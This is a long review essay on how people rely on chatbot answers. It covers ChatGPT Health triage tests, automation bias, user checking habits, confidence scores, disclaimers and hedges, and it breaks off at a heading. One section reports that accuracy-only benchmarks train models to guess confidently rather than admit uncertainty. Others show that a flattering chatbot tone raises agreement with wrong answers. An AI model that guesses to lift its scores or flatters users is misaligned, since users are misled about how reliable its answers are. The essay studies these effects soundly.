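OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 answers. Their main finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

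That figure comes from 64 answers about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of those answers.

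The system was over-cautious with harmless complaints. When patients could safely stay at home and their messages gave only symptoms and history, without test results or vital signs, it told them to see a doctor in 61 of 64 answers. Most people asking from home would have only their symptoms to report.

Each message to ChatGPT Health included instructions to use only the information provided, explain the answer in at most 150 words and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. In March 2026, a group of health informatics researchers replied that this exam-style format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. In their first experiment, five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher on messages written the way patients write.

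The same group's second experiment did not support so broad a claim. In the October revision of their paper, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, report giving the original 60 cases to six leading models. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately:

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
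|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient would write | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient would write | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The most natural format produced the most under-triage, at almost exactly the original headline rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that their data do not support the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage. But none of the free-text answers they counted as under-triage told an emergency patient to wait for days. When the ketoacidosis case came without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (acids that the body makes from fat) immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. Two AI judges then had to reduce this plan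 to a single letter, and they often chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The October paper makes a good case that the 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It is a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health itself, because the researchers tested models through a programming interface rather than testing the product. They acknowledge that their design also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

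Neither team tested users, so neither shows how many patients would have stayed at home. The answers they collected do show what a user would have had to judge. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health reassured the patient by noting that they could still speak in full sentences, which the patient could easily confirm. The version of the case with test results also listed raised carbon dioxide in the blood. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, raised carbon dioxide together with low oxygen and a weak peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) means that breathing may be about to fail. A patient could confirm every fact in the explanation and still not know that ChatGPT Health had based its answer on the wrong one.

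Doctors disagreed about this case too. The clinician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. If the clinician is right, most of the 33 supposed errors were defensible advice. A lay user can hardly be expected to settle a question that experts disagree on.

The free-text answers also gave the patient more to do. About 60% gave advice that depended on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. This can help a lay user, because "go to hospital if your ketones are high" lets her act on a reading instead of a judgement she cannot make. She still needs a meter, and she must follow the plan and trust that the threshold is correct. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out of their answers even the name of an illness mentioned in the conversation,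 so it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that patients will follow conditional instructions.

### When doctors and lay people rate the same answers

In a small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared how doctors and lay people rated chatbot answers. They had three chatbots answer 30 questions from a medical forum. Five doctors and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

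| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

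Doctors saw a clear difference in accuracy between the best and worst chatbots, while lay people trusted all three about equally. But lay people did rate the chatbots differently on whether the advice gave clear steps to take, and their ratings put the chatbots in the same order as the doctors' accuracy ratings. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the lay ratings as showing little separation.

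The ratings of individual answers are more useful here, since a user has to judge the particular answer she gets. The correlation between doctors' ratings of accuracy and lay people's trust was 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For ChatGPT-5, lay trust was more closely related to how logical the doctors found an answer, with a correlation of 0.50. That correlation was 0.45 for Gemini, but there was no such link for Claude. Lay readers may be able to tell whether an argument is logical but not whether its medical premises are true. ChatGPT-5's more accurate answers also tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

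Experts and non-experts agreed even less in an older comparison by Zada and colleagues. The two groups judged 94 ChatGPT-4 answers to medical questions with incomplete information and agreed on only 34% of them, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

The newer study is too small to settle the matter. Its lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and all had or were studying for a degree. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations and found eight statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance. Raters within each group agreed only moderately with one another, which makes any link between the groups look weaker than it is. The doctors found very few invented facts and rated the potential for harm as fairly low, so the lay raters had little chance to show whether they would notice a dangerous answer.

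## Why people often do not check

A user who accepts an AI answer unchecked may be careless, or she may have decided that checking is not worth her time. Checking takes effort, usually turns up no mistake and sometimes misses one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the mistake, how much harm the mistake would do and how much effort the check takes.

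### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. A check saves the user p × d × L on average, so she gains from it when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong answer would cost her $200, a check takes $5 worth of her time, and checks catch half of all errors. Checking then pays only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. Two chatbots on either side of that line give these results:

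| Chance of error | Average saving from a check | Does she check? | Wrong answers she acts on | Her average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $6 | Yes | 3% | $5 for checking + $6 in losses = $11 |
| 4% | $4 | No | 4% | $8 in losses |

The more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but the user acts on more of them because she has sensibly stopped checking. She is still $3 better off per answer. In general, her expected cost is p × L if she doesn't check and c + (1 − d) × p × L if she does, where p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c is the cost of checking, and d is the chance that a check catches an error. She chooses whichever costs less. Both costs fall as p falls, so greater accuracy can't make her worse off as long as she knows all four numbers and bears the whole loss herself.

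That changes when part of the loss falls on someone else. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how much notice he must give before raising the rent, and a wrong answer costs him $200 and his tenant $400. If he counts only his own loss, he stops checking at the same point as before. He checks when the chatbot is wrong 6% of the time, but not when he switches to one that is wrong 4% of the time. The switch cuts his average cost from $11 to $8 but raises the tenant's from $12 to $16, so their combined cost rises from $23 to $24 even though the new chatbot is more accurate. If he had counted the tenant's loss too, he would have kept checking, and their combined cost would have been $17.

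The formula also shows why checking is less worthwhile for a lay person than for a professional. Suppose a pharmacist can look up a drug combination for $1 worth of time and catches 90% of errors. She should check whenever more than about 0.6% of answers are wrong. A patient who spends $5 worth of time and catches 10% of errors should check only if more than 25% are wrong. These figures are invented, but lay people do take longer to check and find fewer errors. For many medical questions, a patient who doesn't check may be right that her own check would achieve little, even though a pharmacist's check would have been worthwhile.

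However, users seldom know these numbers. A patient who mistakes a dangerous headache for a harmless one will set L far too low, and participants in the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how serious their cases were. The patient also needs to know p for the specific answer she received, which may be much higher than the chatbot's average. The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do, for example when a misleading web page persuades her to reject a correct answer.

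### Automation bias

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias for the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgement. This can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In an error of commission, someone follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a patient makes an error of commission if she takes naproxen because a chatbot said it was fine, even though the leaflet in her hand contradicts this.

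*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, which compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 such events. For half the students, the computer announced the events and told them what to do, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

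Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

But over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it (88.67 against 83.68). The aid itself was right on 88. As with the 4% chatbot, users let more of the machine's own errors through but did better overall.

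Saving effort does not explain the errors of commission well. The correct reading was on the same screen, so checking took only a glance and would almost always have found the error. The students also had reason to look, because they thought about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. The missed events are easier to excuse, because the joystick task demanded constant attention and the students had little to lose. Students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

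Skitka's team tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a difference. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably help. Students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits most of these results but is too pessimistic about teaching people the two kinds of error.

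### Complacency, justified trust and distrust

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency as closely related to automation bias. A complacent person monitors a system too little, typically because other tasks compete for their attention. A driver who reads messages while the car steers itself is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias affects the decision itself, and can occur even when a person gives the answer their full attention.

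Justified trust means relying on a system as much as its record justifies. It still leads to some overreliance, which means accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time will accept one wrong answer in a hundred, and may still be right not to check. Uncaught errors alone therefore do not prove that the user is biased.

People can also trust machines too little. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts two earlier findings. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion), while Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's (algorithm appreciation). A user with algorithm aversion may catch more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but only by also rejecting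 correct ones. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

### From pilots to consumers

Experienced pilots make these errors too, although students are closer to ordinary chatbot users. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so surveys that ask chatbot users whether they checked may be unreliable.

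If a sense of responsibility does make people check, consumers are probably less likely to check than professionals. Airlines train and pay pilots to monitor their instruments as part of the job. Nobody has given a patient the job of monitoring a chatbot, and she may well have used it precisely to avoid looking things up herself. Checking its answers is unpaid work for her, and if she skips it, the risk is mostly her own.

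The effort and benefit of checking also differ. A pilot has accurate instruments and can read them, so checking is easy and likely to succeed, and a mistake could kill everyone on board. A patient at home has to find a reliable source before she can check an answer against it. Checking is nearly always worth the effort for the pilot but often isn't for the patient, so a failure to check is stronger evidence of bias in the pilot.

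Errors of omission also mean something different outside the cockpit. The students in the flight experiment almost never missed those six events when they had no aid, so the aid must have made them less watchful. A patient whose chatbot doesn't mention furosemide would probably not have thought of it on her own either. She lacks knowledge, and calling this automation bias would suggest that she could have fixed it by paying attention. Errors of commission are more similar in the two settings, at least when the patient has information at hand that contradicts the answer.

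### Users who weigh the effort

People who use chatbots for their work sometimes describe the trade-off explicitly. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), from City St George's, University of London, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots of their choice for half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do. They asked the participants to think aloud and then interviewed them.

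Seven factors influenced whether the researchers checked an answer: the type of task, how important they thought checking was, its drawbacks and benefits, how accurate the answer seemed, how much they trusted the chatbot, whether the answer seemed relevant, and whether the conversation was coherent. One participant noticed that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but accepted the error because it didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where the paper's data came from, because she needed to understand the dataset. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further.

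Six people also put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. This is often sensible, because it saves them from checking material they never use. But an unchecked claim can shape someone's thinking in the meantime, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the check may never happen. A patient with a question about tonight's tablets has no later chance to check the answer.

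The researchers who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, while newcomers often did not check at all. The newcomers may have judged correctly that checking was not worth the effort, since they would have taken longer and found less, but they were also the most likely to be misled. One admitted to accepting answers that sounded plausible.

Some of the reasons people did not check had little to do with whether checking was worth the effort. Chatbots often opened by paraphrasing the question, which made the rest of the answer look more relevant than it was. Participants discovered only after reading further that the sources did not address what they had asked. One participant checked a quotation, found it roughly right, and did not check the next two, although one successful check is only weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable.

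Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied professionals working in or near their own fields and excluded tasks that gave no opportunity to check. They acknowledge that thinking aloud reveals deliberate decisions better than quick ones, so the study probably makes users look more deliberate than they are.

A larger experiment suggests that many people don't decide case by case whether to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and the answers were wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or use anything else, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

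Eighty-two participants opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some questions. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked how participants had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Few followed the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

People were not measurably more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't check only the wrong ones. The questions were of similar kinds and each paid the same small reward, about 10 pence, so checking all of them or none of them could be reasonable. Apart from personal habit, trust was the strongest predictor of checking. People who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere, and one wrote, "I use chatgpt through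 my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Whether such trust is justified depends on how often the chatbot is right about the things they ask.

Checking on the open web didn't measurably improve people's accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. For instance, elephants are more famous for recognizing themselves in mirrors, although dolphins were shown to do it earlier. Because checking made so little measurable difference, the 63 people who never looked at other websites may have saved time without losing much accuracy. People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, but they scored no higher on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so they may just have been better at the task.

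The experiment probably overstates how much people check in ordinary life. Participants knew that an extension was recording their browsing and had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Warmth and "cognitive surrender"

A chatbot's cheerful tone can make people more likely to believe it, even when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, whose answers had the same content but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emotional words, emojis and an offer of further help. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version. This extra agreement is a bias, because the tone is not evidence of accuracy. Saving effort can explain why people ignore a chatbot's sources, but it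 does not explain this bias.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. It did not measurably change whether they checked, or how often they found the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong.

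Shaw and Nave argue that people often stop thinking for themselves when AI is available. They call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task while still thinking about the whole.

In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

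| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it is still large. A user with no expertise could also find the mistake in these puzzles in about ten seconds. If the ball cost 10 cents, for example, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

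Shaw and Nave's term "surrender" is stronger than their experiments support. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted every case in which they followed it (73.2%) as surrender, and every case in which they rejected it and found the right answer (19.7%) as offloading. Someone who thought hard and found the AI's explanation convincing would count as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave say that surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best choice. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they also argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

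Consulting the AI did not hurt participants on average. Even when the AI was right only half the time, participants with access to it in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without. Today's chatbots are far more accurate on puzzles like these.

The third experiment tested whether people would take more care if they had a reason to. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. This suggests that people failed to check partly because the stakes were low, as the formula would predict. But the feedback also showed participants that the AI made mistakes, and everyone who got the rewards also got the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more. Even with both, participants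 followed most of the wrong answers.

The clearest sign of bias is how confident people felt. In the first experiment, average confidence rose 12 points, from 65% without AI to 77% with it, while accuracy rose about five points. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI. An overconfident person can weigh the effort and benefits of checking well and still skip worthwhile checks, because she underestimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

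## Telling users how likely an answer is to be wrong

One remedy for users' overconfidence is for the chatbot to state its confidence in each answer, meaning its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Users could then concentrate on the doubtful answers, but only if the estimates are lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a calibrated chatbot says it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. A chatbot can have either without the other, as in an invented example where three chatbots give the same ten answers, six of them right, but with different confidence.

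| Answer | Right or wrong | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | Right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | Right | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | Right | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 7 | Wrong | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 8 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 9 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | Wrong | 60% | 40% | 95% |

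Suppose two chatbots each answer ten questions and get six right. Chatbot A is 60% confident in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. If she has time to check five, she has to pick them at random, and on average they will include two of the four wrong ones. Chatbot B is also calibrated, because it gets four of its five 80% answers right and two of its five 40% answers right. If she checks the five marked 40%, they will include three of the four wrong ones.

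Chatbot C is very overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.4%, but it always gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. A user who has learned that 95% signals a likely error can find all four wrong answers with four checks. A new user who takes 95% at face value might not check any.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for chatbot A (no better than a coin toss), 0.71 for B and 1 for C.

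*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare models with their users. Each model's confidence came from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The models' AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' was about 0.59 or 0.60. The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but the result shows that a model's probabilities can contain useful information about its errors that its ordinary written answers don't convey.

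Even a good confidence score covers only the question the user asked, so it would not protect the patient who never mentioned furosemide.

### The same warning on every answer

A disclaimer is a general notice that the system can make mistakes, worded the same for every answer. It has the same weakness as chatbot A, without even giving a number. Because it appears on right and wrong answers alike, seeing it tells the user nothing about this one:

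P(wrong | disclaimer) = P(wrong).

A disclaimer may still help someone who believes that chatbots are never wrong, by raising her estimate of the chance of error across the board. That could persuade her to check everything, but it can't tell her which answers to check. (Its legal effect is a separate matter.)

Chatbots also used to put medical disclaimers in the answers themselves. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 common patient questions, three times each, and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

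The 2022 baseline is unreliable because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicine safety and drug interactions, so a patient asking about naproxen would hardly ever have seen one.

For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure does not fit their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers on 26–69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

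Patients have lost less than the headline finding suggests, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor. They also tested models through a programming interface, which would not show any standing notice on a chatbot's website. They want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimers could help users decide which answers to check, but the mere presence of a disclaimer could not, because every answer would have one.

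A newer test suggests that the decline has not been steady. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) put 50 patient questions to two OpenAI models and counted the answers in which the model used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role. On the ChatGPT website, 6% of GPT-5.3's answers did so, compared with about 25% of GPT-5.4's. Through the programming interface, the shares were 10% and 42%. This measure differs too much from Sharma's to extend that series, but the gap between the website and the programming interface is a reason to doubt that either study's interface results describe what patients see.

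### Why models guess

A chatbot can also abstain when its confidence is too low, either by declining to answer or by sending the user to a person, so the user doesn't have to interpret a score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by OpenAI researchers, explains why models have tended to guess instead.

Some errors come from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

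The model could still say that it doesn't know. But most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, its average score is

- p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p if it guesses
- 0 if it abstains.

Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess when they are unsure.

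Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer still earns one and an abstention earns none. Answering then pays on average only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

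| Chance the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.8 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions of the leading tests. They argue that an extra test for made-up facts would do little while the leading tests still reward guessing.

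The right threshold depends on who is asking. If a right answer does the user an amount of good V and a wrong one does her an amount of harm L, an answer is better than none when its probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(L + V). For a drug dose where an error does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 95%. This assumes that getting no answer leaves her no better or worse off. A patient with a doctor can ask the doctor instead, but one without may rely on her own guess, which may be worse than a chatbot answer with a 70% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reasonably consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in a general test, but a company that runs a health chatbot has to weigh those harms.

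### How far models have moved

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., April 2026) says that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models and that accuracy is still a dominant headline measure. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned to abstain, so a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, has to give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Suppose one model gets 60% right and 40% wrong, while another gets 55% right and 10% wrong and abstains on 35%. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and an abstention scores zero. The first model has higher accuracy, but it averages −0.6 points per question and the second averages 0.25.

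Researchers have begun to use such penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, and deducts four points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The systems receive only the questions and are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they abstain by default.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea in training, where the model states its confidence with each answer. One version of the reward gives a point for a right answer and deducts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. On average, the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right. An operator can then withhold any answer whose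 stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

### What users did with hedges

Early evidence on hedging was encouraging. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Agreement with the AI fell from 80.9% without hedges to 74.8% with them, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

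People with no AI did slightly better still, at 74.2%. The AI was wrong half the time, far more often than today's chatbots, so almost any extra caution would help. Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The experiment could therefore test whether hedges make people more careful, but not whether well-placed hedges make them more careful about the answers most likely to be wrong.

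Small changes of wording matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A developer who wanted to convey 75% confidence would struggle to choose a phrase from this list, because people treated "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differently even though they mean much the same.

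Steyvers and colleagues collected people's judgements of answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, then analysed only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

The matched hedges did not make participants' own answers more accurate. The multiple-choice questions were too specialised for most participants, who had only their own knowledge and the model's answer to go on, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful did not tell them which answer was right. A hedge is useful mainly if it leads the user to check the answer, and this experiment was not designed to test whether it does.

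### Numbers, diagrams and highlighted words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates who did not work in medicine eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw it in one of three forms.

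| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A diagram with a score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more, although it was meant to point out doubt. The diagram reduced web searches as well as clicks. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, their judgement was still no more accurate, which makes the diagram a poor substitute for checking.

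There was weak evidence that showing a single score directs users' checking toward wrong answers. Participants who saw one reported using their own web search for about 40% of the right answers and just over half of the wrong ones. The gap was nearly as large in the group that saw no scores (48% and 57%).

The scores may have been at fault. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select them for quality, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. The highlighting reflected how likely the model was to choose each word. A word can score badly because several synonyms would have done as well, and a false statement in standard phrasing can score well. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displays that a developer could easily build now, but weaker evidence about scores that separate right answers from wrong ones well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*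 (2026) cites earlier work that found the same limit. In that work, confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

Users also disagree about what a percentage means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead someone who read it that way. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

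Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. For some users, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with matching wording. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and answers marked low confidence at 3.62. The difference is real but tiny, given that 30% meant the answer was probably wrong. The experiment measured opinions of a stranger's conversation, so people might respond more strongly to a warning about their own medication.

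### Asking the same question again

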